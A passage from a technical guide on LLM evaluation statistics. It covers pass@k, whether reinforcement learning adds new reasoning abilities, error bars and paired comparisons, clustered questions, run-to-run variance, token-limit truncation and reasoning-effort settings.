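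The same rule helped Chen and colleagues in 2021. Their best code model solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample and 77.5% when allowed 100. When the rule chose which sample to submit, the model solved 44.5%. Choosing by total log-probability instead could be slightly worse than picking at random in their tests, but it gave Hariri and colleagues a small gain, to 77.5%. A selection rule therefore needs to be tested again on each kind of model and task.

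A model that grades responses without seeing the reference answer can do better. Hariri and colleagues tested this on 186 newer contest problems by having Qwen3.6 score the reasoning in each response and submitting the highest-scoring one. For four sets of responses from Qwen3.6 and gpt-oss-20b, this method scored 8 to 16 points below pass@80. Pass@k is an upper limit on what selection can achieve from the same responses, and selection will probably score lower in practice.

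On multiple-choice tests, guessing also raises pass@k. Blind guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of 94%. In the same study, gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort averaged 45% on 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, and its pass@80 was 82%. It got 650 questions wrong all 80 times. Random guessing would almost never do that, so the model must have consistently preferred wrong options on those questions. The 82% is still a poor estimate of how many questions it could solve by reasoning.

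### Rankings at different values of k

Changing $k$ usually reorders only models with similar scores. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, ranked 20 models on four contests with 80 samples per question. On the hardest contest, HMMT 2025, the rankings by pass@2 and by average accuracy had a Kendall correlation of 0.937, so about 6 of the 190 pairs of models were in the opposite order.

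The team also tried combining one sampled response per question with one greedy response. This made the ranking vary less from run to run but could bias it. With all four contests pooled, the combined ranking had a correlation of 0.786 with the 80-sample ranking, compared with 0.865 for the sampled responses alone.

Pass@k also takes more samples to give a stable ranking. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) found that the order of 11 models on HMMT 2025 settled after an average of 44 samples per question with average accuracy and about 70 with pass@k. On the two years of the AIME, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle within 80 samples. The test partly favoured average accuracy, because it treated the ranking by 80-sample average accuracy as the correct one. If pass@k really orders two models differently than average accuracy does, more samples won't remove the disagreement.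 But the comparison does support using average accuracy to rank models by how they do on one attempt.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

The choice of $k$ has mattered most in a dispute about reinforcement learning that uses a verifier's result as the reward. This training reliably raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

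*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, code and questions about images, using the same zero-shot prompt and temperature for both. The trained models scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes correct responses more frequent but reduces the range of problems a model can solve.

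Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. In a hypothetical two-question benchmark, a base model solves one question 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

The training method makes this outcome plausible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the model learns from its own samples, so a problem it never solves provides no correct reasoning to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that one family of these algorithms can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

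#### Lucky answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. This is a serious problem at large $k$. A program guessing random integers from 0 to 999 would have a pass@1,024 of 64% on the AIME. They therefore credited a correct answer only if a model grader also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

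Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning for the hardest questions that the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing can't explain most of these successes, though six AIME questions are too few to be conclusive. Wen and colleagues' result covers far more responses but depends on the grader. If the grader rejected sound reasoning more often when the base model presented it untidily, the comparison would be biased towards the trained model.

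Code is a cleaner test, because guessing a program that passes every unit test is almost impossible. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in code, but Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a later version of LiveCodeBench. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters also stayed well ahead of their starting models, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead shrank. That experiment stopped at $k=16$, before most of Yue and colleagues' curves crossed, so it is weak evidence against the reversal.

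#### Gains that the total hides

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@k doesn't rule out new abilities. Training typically draws about eight responses per problem. If one of eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on such a problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256. It can also make the model's responses less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems.

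In their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, continuing from the 5th pass through the training data to the 20th raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight responses were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model can still learn from these problems because each wrong response receives a reward of −1, which can push the model away from its mistakes. An algorithm that compares each response only with the average of its group would learn nothing from eight responses that all scored −1.

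They also followed individual problems. During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved. The total shows only the net loss, so papers that claim a new ability should also list which problems changed.

A list of problems that only the trained model solved still needs a check against chance. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates greater reliability on problems that both models can solve from true expansion, where the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of samples. No finite test can establish that the base model could never solve a problem. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some problems will appear to become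 solvable even if the model hasn't changed. Drawing a second batch of 256 samples per problem from the base model would show how many do.

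## How many questions and samples a comparison needs

Chance affects a pass@1 score in two ways. A different set of similar questions would have been slightly easier or harder for the model, and if the testers sample responses, a second run on the same questions would give different marks. Drawing more samples reduces only the error from sampling. A score from 64 responses to each of 30 contest questions can therefore be very precise for those questions and still be a poor guide to how the model would do on next year's contest.

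### Two sources of error

Suppose that testers draw $N$ questions at random from a large pool and sample $K$ responses to each, and that $p$ is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(p) + E[p(1-p)]/K}{N}$$

$\text{Var}(p)$ measures how much the success probability differs between questions. The term $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single right-or-wrong mark. It is zero for a question the model always or never solves, and largest when $p$ is one half. $E$ averages this term over the questions. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the value it estimates. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of that value.

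Suppose a test the size of the AIME has 15 questions that the model solves 90% of the time and 15 that it solves 10% of the time. The model's average score is 50%. Each question's solve rate $p$ is 0.4 away from that average, so $\text{Var}(p)$ is 0.16, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 for both kinds of question.

| Samples per question | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error for questions of this kind | 9.1 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
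| Standard error for these 30 questions only | 5.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The bottom row leaves out $\text{Var}(p)$ because the questions are fixed. In the top row, even unlimited sampling would leave an error of 7.3 points. Adding questions reduces the error much more than adding samples. With 120 responses, a tester gets an error of 7.8 points from four samples on each of 30 questions, but 4.6 points from one sample on each of 120 questions.

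A common mistake is to treat four responses to each of 30 questions as 120 independent results. Balunovic and colleagues calculate MathArena's accuracy intervals this way. In the example, this gives a standard error of 4.6 points, when it should be 7.8 for accuracy on questions of this kind and 2.7 for accuracy on these 30 questions alone. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same effect on 99 recent LeetCode problems, with 16 models and five runs per problem. Treating the runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for those 99.

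### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The two rows of the table estimate different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the test. The best estimate of both is often the same average, but the error bars differ. Two models can therefore clearly differ in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy is weak.

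Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that benchmark accuracy is the right target only when the particular questions matter, as in a driving test with a published question list or a set of important open problems. Most people who cite an AIME score mean it as evidence of mathematical ability, so they need the larger error bar. Even that error bar is an idealisation, because nobody draws AIME questions at random from a pool, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their problems were just the most recent ones. The larger error bar accounts for chance in which contest problems appeared, but not for the difference between contest problems and other mathematics.

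Keller and colleagues also recommend a way to get more information from the same results, called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, every language model has an ability $a$, every question has a difficulty $d$, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the marks, treating the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. A model's generalized accuracy is its average chance of success over that distribution. The method is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities (the abilities) with random ones (the difficulties).

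The researchers applied such mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. In the results NIST published with the report, the mixed model's accuracy estimates on GPQA Diamond were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions such as a single difficulty scale, which would fit badly if one language model were strong in physics and weak in chemistry while another were the reverse.

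The fitted difficulties show that GPQA's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' actual difficulty for the models. The method also separates the two sources of error. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to each question were more consistent on the table task than on the fallacies task, but their success varied more between questions. Extra samples would therefore reduce the error more on the fallacies task, and extra questions would reduce it more on the table task.

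### Why a single greedy run still has error

A greedy score is still uncertain as an estimate of greedy accuracy on similar questions, even though repeated runs give the same score apart from the effects of rounding. Under greedy decoding every $p$ in the formula is 0 or 1, so the response term is zero, but $\text{Var}(p)$ increases to make up the difference. A greedy score of 50% on 30 questions therefore has a standard error of 9.1 points, the same as a single sampled run with that score.

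Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions on which the model's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the model samples at temperature 1, $\text{Var}(p)$ is 1/12 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 1/6, for a total variance of 1/4 per question with one sample. Two samples per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, four reduce it by half, and unlimited samples reduce it by two thirds. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly the questions whose success probability was above one half, and always misses those below. $\text{Var}(p)$ is then 1/4, and repeated sampling can't reduce it. With 30 questions, the standard error stays at 9.1 points under greedy decoding, whereas many samples at temperature 1 would reduce it to 5.3.

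Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, as it did for models X and Y in the section on greedy decoding. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard questions, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels when testers subtract one score from the other. To benefit from this, testers need to compare the marks question by question. For example, if models A and B each give one response to every question in MATH-500, testers would compare A's mark with B's on each question.

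| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 33 |
| A wrong | 17 | 70 |

A scores 82.6% and B scores 79.4%. Treating the scores as coming from separate tests gives the 3.2-point difference a standard error of 2.5 points, so it could easily be chance. The paired calculation uses the difference in marks on each question, which is 1 for 33 questions, −1 for 17 and 0 for the other 450. This gives a standard error of 1.4 points, and the difference is 2.3 times that. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 would occur only about 3% of the time.

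Readers rarely have the per-question scores needed to calculate the paired standard error of the difference between two models. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on tests with one response per question, this error is usually close to $\sqrt{a(1-a)/N}$, where $a$ is the accuracy of either model and $N$ is the number of questions. At 80% accuracy on MATH-500 it is 1.8 points, so a difference of less than about 3.5 points is inconclusive. At 50% on the AIME, the threshold is about 18 points.

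#### Why pairing makes repeated samples more useful

Zhou and colleagues found that repeating runs added little precision on their LeetCode problems. Models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little randomness to average out. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. These figures are for a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures.

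Wang found that averaging repeated responses to each question usually helps a great deal when comparing models. For typical pairs of models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points with one response per question and no pairing. Pairing or averaging alone reduces it to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to 2 to 4 points.

The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to one model's score, where differences in question difficulty dominate. Pairing removes most of those differences and leaves mainly randomness that repetition can reduce. In the AIME-sized example, suppose the same questions are easy and hard for a second model, and its chance of success differs from the first model's by the same small amount on each. As $K$ goes from 1 to 64, the unpaired standard error of the difference falls only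 from 12.9 to 10.4 points, while the paired one falls from 7.7 to about 1.0. Real models match less closely than this, but two versions of the same model may come close.

#### Planning the size of a test

Testers can estimate in advance how large a difference a test is likely to detect. In Miller's formula, the number of questions needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ is

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left(V + s_A/K + s_B/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

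Here $V$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' success probabilities, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are each model's average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its success probability on a question. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

Miller's worked example assumes evenly spread success probabilities with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Miller uses 1/9 for $V$ and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, even with the randomness of responses removed. But these assumptions give a $V$ of 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. With one response per question, the test would need about 3,600 questions. The table uses the corrected $V$ to show the smallest difference, in points, that each benchmark would detect 80% of the time.

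| Benchmark | Questions | 1 sample | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 33.0 | 20.9 | 16.5 | 15.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

These figures are for generalized accuracy, and they would be smaller for closely related models. Going from 1 to 4 samples helps much more than going from 16 to 64. With one response per question, GSM8K takes 1,319 responses and detects a 5-point difference, while AIME with 64 responses per question takes 1,920 and detects only a 15-point difference. The test also has to be hard enough, because GSM8K's extra questions are useless for comparing two models that both score 97% on it.

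### Spending a fixed budget

If adding questions takes no extra work, testers who want a precise score for one model should use as many as possible and sample each one once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance and three features of the prompt for only 2.7%, so the paper's planning method added more questions before trying more prompts.

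New questions with reliable answers are often expensive, however. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of runs per question is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\text{Var}(p)} \times \frac{\text{cost of a question}}{\text{cost of a response}}}$$

On these problems, running each question more than once becomes worthwhile when a new question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response. Five runs are best when it costs between 70 and 90 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little, since using five when questions are ten times as expensive as assumed widens the interval by only 1.3%. Two or three runs are useful whatever a question costs, because you can't tell from a single run how much of the error comes from the questions and how much from the responses.

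Testers also don't have to repeat every question equally often. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for dividing a budget between new tasks and repeated runs. With 1,100 responses per model on LiveCodeBench, the method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

### Questions that come in groups

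The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain related questions, such as several about one passage or the same problem in several languages. If a model misreads a passage, it may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated questions.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. Grouping has no effect when $\rho$ is 0, and each group counts as a single question when $\rho$ is 1. Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which allow for such correlations, from Anthropic models' results. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 school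 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice the ordinary one.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of a school problem from one template by changing details such as the numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When Qiu instead drew 10 problems from each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Those 100 problems are equivalent to only about 13 independent ones under the correction formula, with $\rho$ estimated at 0.74. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignored the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

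Grouping matters less when the related questions have less in common. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and differences between projects explained only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Even so, Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects provide only as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

Repeated responses to one question are also a group, so pooling them and treating them as independent gives the wrong confidence interval. The same applies to responses with rotated answer options. Four rotations of GPQA Diamond produce 792 responses from only 198 questions.

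### Small tests and the normal approximation

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Thirty results are often too few for this approximation, especially when the score is close to 0% or 100%. A model that gets 29 of 30 AIME questions right would have an interval from 90% to 103%. If it gets all 30 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

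*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of tests. Intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained it in 92.5% of tests with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed marks, also produced intervals that were too narrow.

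For one model with one response per question, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate. The Wilson interval runs from 83% to 99% for 29 correct answers out of 30, and from 89% to 100% for a perfect score. When questions came in groups, or two models took the same small test, only Bayesian methods designed for those cases kept coverage close to 95%. The main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that those methods assume. But in tests where that assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the CLT ones.

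Small paired tests have a similar problem. Suppose A solves five questions that B misses on a 30-question AIME contest, and B solves none that A misses. The normal approximation puts the 16.7-point difference at 2.4 standard errors, enough to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. But if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and all five would favor the same model 1 time in 16, or 6%. With one response per question, a model therefore needs a lead of at least six questions, or 20 points, to pass the threshold. To rank models, Balunovic and colleagues use a paired permutation test, which extends this reasoning to averages of several responses. The test randomly swaps the two models' results many times and counts how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one.

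### How much scores vary between runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest variation on AIME 2024 and AMC'23. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because a score based on independent responses to 30 questions can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points. In the team's later results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

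Sun and colleagues published the score of every run. Over 64 runs on AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored from 20.0% to 43.3%. Its average was 25.0% after 4 runs, 32.4% after 18 and 31.2% after all 64. The 7-billion-parameter version ranged from 36.7% to 70.0%, so its worst run was below the smaller model's best. Two runs of the smaller model differ by about 7 points on average, a gap that researchers could easily present as an improvement.

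The team then estimated how many runs would bring the average within 1 point of its long-run value with 90% confidence. Across four DeepSeek models, the estimates were 73 to 116 runs for AIME 2024, 69 to 94 for AIME 2025 and 14 to 28 for GPQA Diamond, which has more questions. A fixed number such as 64 is therefore too many for some tests and too few for others. These estimates cover only accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, so they don't include the error from the choice of questions. The runs also need different random seeds, since averaging copies of one seed's responses adds no information.

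*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 10 reasoning strategies and 12 models 30 times each on six tasks. The strategies included asking directly, asking for a chain of thought and searching through many partial solutions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best strategy beat its closest competitor in only 77% of paired runs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, averaging four runs of each strategy would raise this to about 93%, and averaging ten would raise it to about 99%.

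Setting the temperature to 0 did not noticeably reduce the spread in the cases the researchers tested. Many of these strategies make several calls to a commercial API and some make random choices of their own, so the result applies less directly to a single greedy response. The researchers also attributed about 1% of the variance in marks to run-to-run shifts that affected a whole test, while about a quarter of the variance had no identified cause. Much of that quarter may be ordinary randomness in individual responses, which tends to cancel across a large test.

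### Re-testing published gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues used repeated runs to check whether published training methods had improved small reasoning models. They tested all the models with the same software on A100 GPUs, using ten seeds for each AIME and AMC test. Several of the models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B trained further with reinforcement learning, and the original model scored 28.7 ± 4.8 on AIME 2024.

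The figure after the ± is the standard deviation between single runs. It is not the error of the average, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.5 points for the original model. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{10}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. For DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0 ± 6.6, the gain is 8.3 points and its standard error is 2.6 points, so the gain is 3.2 standard errors. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

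| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | Gain in standard errors | Gain on AIME 2025 | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | +0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | +2.6 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +2.4 | 0.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | +3.3 | 1.4 | +1.7 | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | +6.0 | 2.6 | +1.7 | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | +7.6 | 3.7 | +4.7 | 2.3 |
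| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | +8.3 | 3.2 | +8.0 | 3.7 |

With ten runs per model, a gain above about 2.1 standard errors would be significant in a single comparison. Making seven comparisons increases the chance of a lucky result, and correcting for this raises the threshold to about 3.0. FastCuRL and DeepScaleR exceed that threshold on AIME 2024, but only DeepScaleR also exceeds it on AIME 2025. This agrees with the researchers' conclusion that DeepScaleR was the only one of these models to improve robustly. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on benchmarks that included the AIME, but none of their three models shows a clear gain here.

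An average of ten runs varies much less than a single run, so DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gain can lie within the range of the original model's single runs and still be too large to attribute to the seeds. The paper's opening figure gives a harsher impression. It shows the improvements falling within that range, and the caption suggests that the newer models are therefore not significantly better. That comparison is a fair warning about papers that report only one run.

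These standard errors cover only the randomness of the responses, so the AIME 2024 columns give benchmark accuracy on 30 particular questions. A gain on those questions may not carry over to others. LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with further reinforcement learning, beat that base model by 10.0 points, or 6.4 standard errors, on AIME 2024 but scored 0.9 points lower than it on AIME 2025. Running more seeds on the 2024 questions would only have made the 10-point gain look more certain.

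Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such results as overfitting, meaning that the training or the choice of settings suited the older questions specifically. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that most leading models had been exposed to AIME 2024 problems, which makes that year's scores hard to trust. LIMR and its base model both scored only about 8% on AIME 2025, so it is also possible that the problems were too hard to show much difference between them.

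Models trained on worked reasoning from stronger models held up better. OpenThinker-7B beat its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 18.2 points on AIME 2024 and 18.7 on AIME 2025. Each gain is more than eight standard errors, and the AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence of a general improvement than extra runs on AIME 2024 would have been.

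## Token limits, reasoning effort and test software

Repeated runs can't correct for a setting that lowers one model's score every time. Token limits, the reasoning effort levels of commercial models and the default settings of test software can all do this.

### How a token limit becomes a wrong answer

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, the usual mistake is to copy a token limit from a set-up for models that answer directly. A reasoning model then reaches the limit before it writes a final answer. The verifier finds no boxed answer and gives the response a zero, the same mark as for a wrong answer.

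*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model on one task at several token limits. At limits of 64 tokens or fewer, every response hit the limit. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses hit the limit and the model scored 51.55%. At 512 tokens, 3.0% hit the limit and the model scored 92.04%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran a similar sweep on mathematics benchmarks with DeepScaleR-1.5B and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled models. Lower limits reduced scores, especially on problems that need long solutions, and the loss varied by model and benchmark. Published limits vary enough for this to matter. Of the 20 models in their survey with a known limit for AIME 2024, 17 had a limit of 32,768 tokens and three had a limit of about 3,000.

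Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, split a score into two parts. If $F(b)$ is the share of responses that finish within a limit of $b$ tokens, then

$$\text{score} = F(b)\,a_{\text{done}} + (1-F(b))\,a_{\text{cut}}$$

where $a_{\text{done}}$ is the accuracy of the finished responses and $a_{\text{cut}}$ the accuracy of the truncated ones. They ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. With thinking mode on, 37.4% of responses finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. The truncated ones scored 31.8%, which gives a total of 56.9%. With thinking mode off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same limit, so the low score was not due to a lack of mathematical ability.

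In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), lowering Qwen3-4B's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 cut its average score on four benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of responses hit the lower limit. The finished responses could have contributed only about 7 points, so most of the 31.9% must have come from truncated ones. Truncated responses could score because the verifier searched for an answer in several ways and, if those failed, took the last number in the text. Some responses also state the right answer early and then keep checking it.

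### Why one low limit penalises longer responses

Suppose a wordy model writes twice as many tokens as a concise model on every question. With a limit of $b$ tokens, it finishes only the questions that the concise model would finish within $b/2$, so it can never finish more questions than the concise model at the same limit. In the invented example below, the concise model gets 70% of its finished responses right, the wordy model gets 80%, and truncated responses score zero.

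| Token limit | Concise model finishes | Concise model's score | Wordy model finishes | Wordy model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 50% | 35.0 | 20% | 16.0 |
| 8,000 | 80% | 56.0 | 50% | 40.0 |
| 16,000 | 95% | 66.5 | 80% | 64.0 |
| 32,000 | 99% | 69.3 | 95% | 76.0 |

The concise model leads by 19 points at the lowest token limit and trails by almost 7 points at the highest. The example exaggerates the loss because truncation, like looping, mostly affects questions a model would often get wrong anyway. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong even when they finished well before the limit.

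Nie and colleagues found that, at 512 tokens with thinking on, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9%, Qwen3.5-9B 15.5% and Qwen3.5-27B 18.4%. With thinking off, all three scored between 93% and 96%. Only 0.7% of the 27B model's thinking-on responses finished within the limit. They describe this as a penalty that grows with model size, but the longer reasoning of the newer Qwen3.5 generation is a more likely cause, because the 9B model is hardly bigger than the 8B one and did worse than the 27B.

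Cutting each model's tokens by the same proportion doesn't remove the problem. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested commercial models on AIME questions with 10% to 70% of the tokens they needed. At 10%, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models scored 0% while Grok scored 83%. Gemini scored 17% with truncated reasoning and 67% with none. The limit may have applied differently to each model's hidden reasoning, which would make such comparisons even harder to interpret.

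### Reporting truncated responses

Inference engines and APIs normally return a reason for stopping with each response, so testers can count how many responses hit the token limit. They should publish the share of truncated responses next to each model's score. If truncated responses score zero, this share is also the most that a higher limit could add to the score. A model that scores 70% with 2% of its responses truncated could reach at most 72%, while one that scores 70% with 15% truncated could reach 85%.

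Leaving truncated responses out of the average is not a fair correction. It would raise Qwen3-8B's score from 56.9% to 99.0%, but the higher figure covers only the questions the model could answer in under 512 tokens, which are probably the easiest. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) counted GPT-5's truncated responses as wrong on a binary addition task. Excluding them would have raised accuracy for some problem sizes by up to 0.58 on the paper's normalised scale.

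It is better to raise the limit until few responses reach it and scores stop rising, then use that limit for every model. Some models can't use a higher limit, however. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published gains, they gave models based on Qwen2.5-Math 4,096 tokens and the others 32,768, to suit each model's architecture.

A higher token limit also won't help a response that is stuck in a loop. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports the truncation rate for every model and question category, and the difference in pass rate between truncated and finished responses. Only one combination of model and category had enough truncation to raise concern, because the model kept generating stray accent marks endlessly. Testers should therefore read some of the truncated responses before raising the limit.

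### Reasoning-effort settings

Many commercial models now have an effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the software sends the level to the model with the prompt, and the model has learned in training how thorough to be at each level. In the company's example, high effort produced about seven times as many tokens as a lower level. A token limit only cuts a response off, so testers who raise the effort may have to raise the limit too.

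The table gives independent results from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and *Claude Fable 5.1* pages, using version 5.0 of the company's index. Both models were released in September 2026 and already have successors.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra, score | GPT-6 Astra, output tokens | GPT-6 Astra, minutes per task | Claude Fable 5.1, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 38 |
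| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 43 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 47 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 50 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 49 |

Changing the reasoning effort alone moves each model's score by 12 to 14 points, more than the gap between the two models at any one level. Raising Astra's effort from low to medium adds 9 points and uses 8 million more tokens, while going from medium to max adds 5 points and uses another 36 million. Astra's default is medium, so a tester who doesn't set the level would measure a score 5 points below its best.

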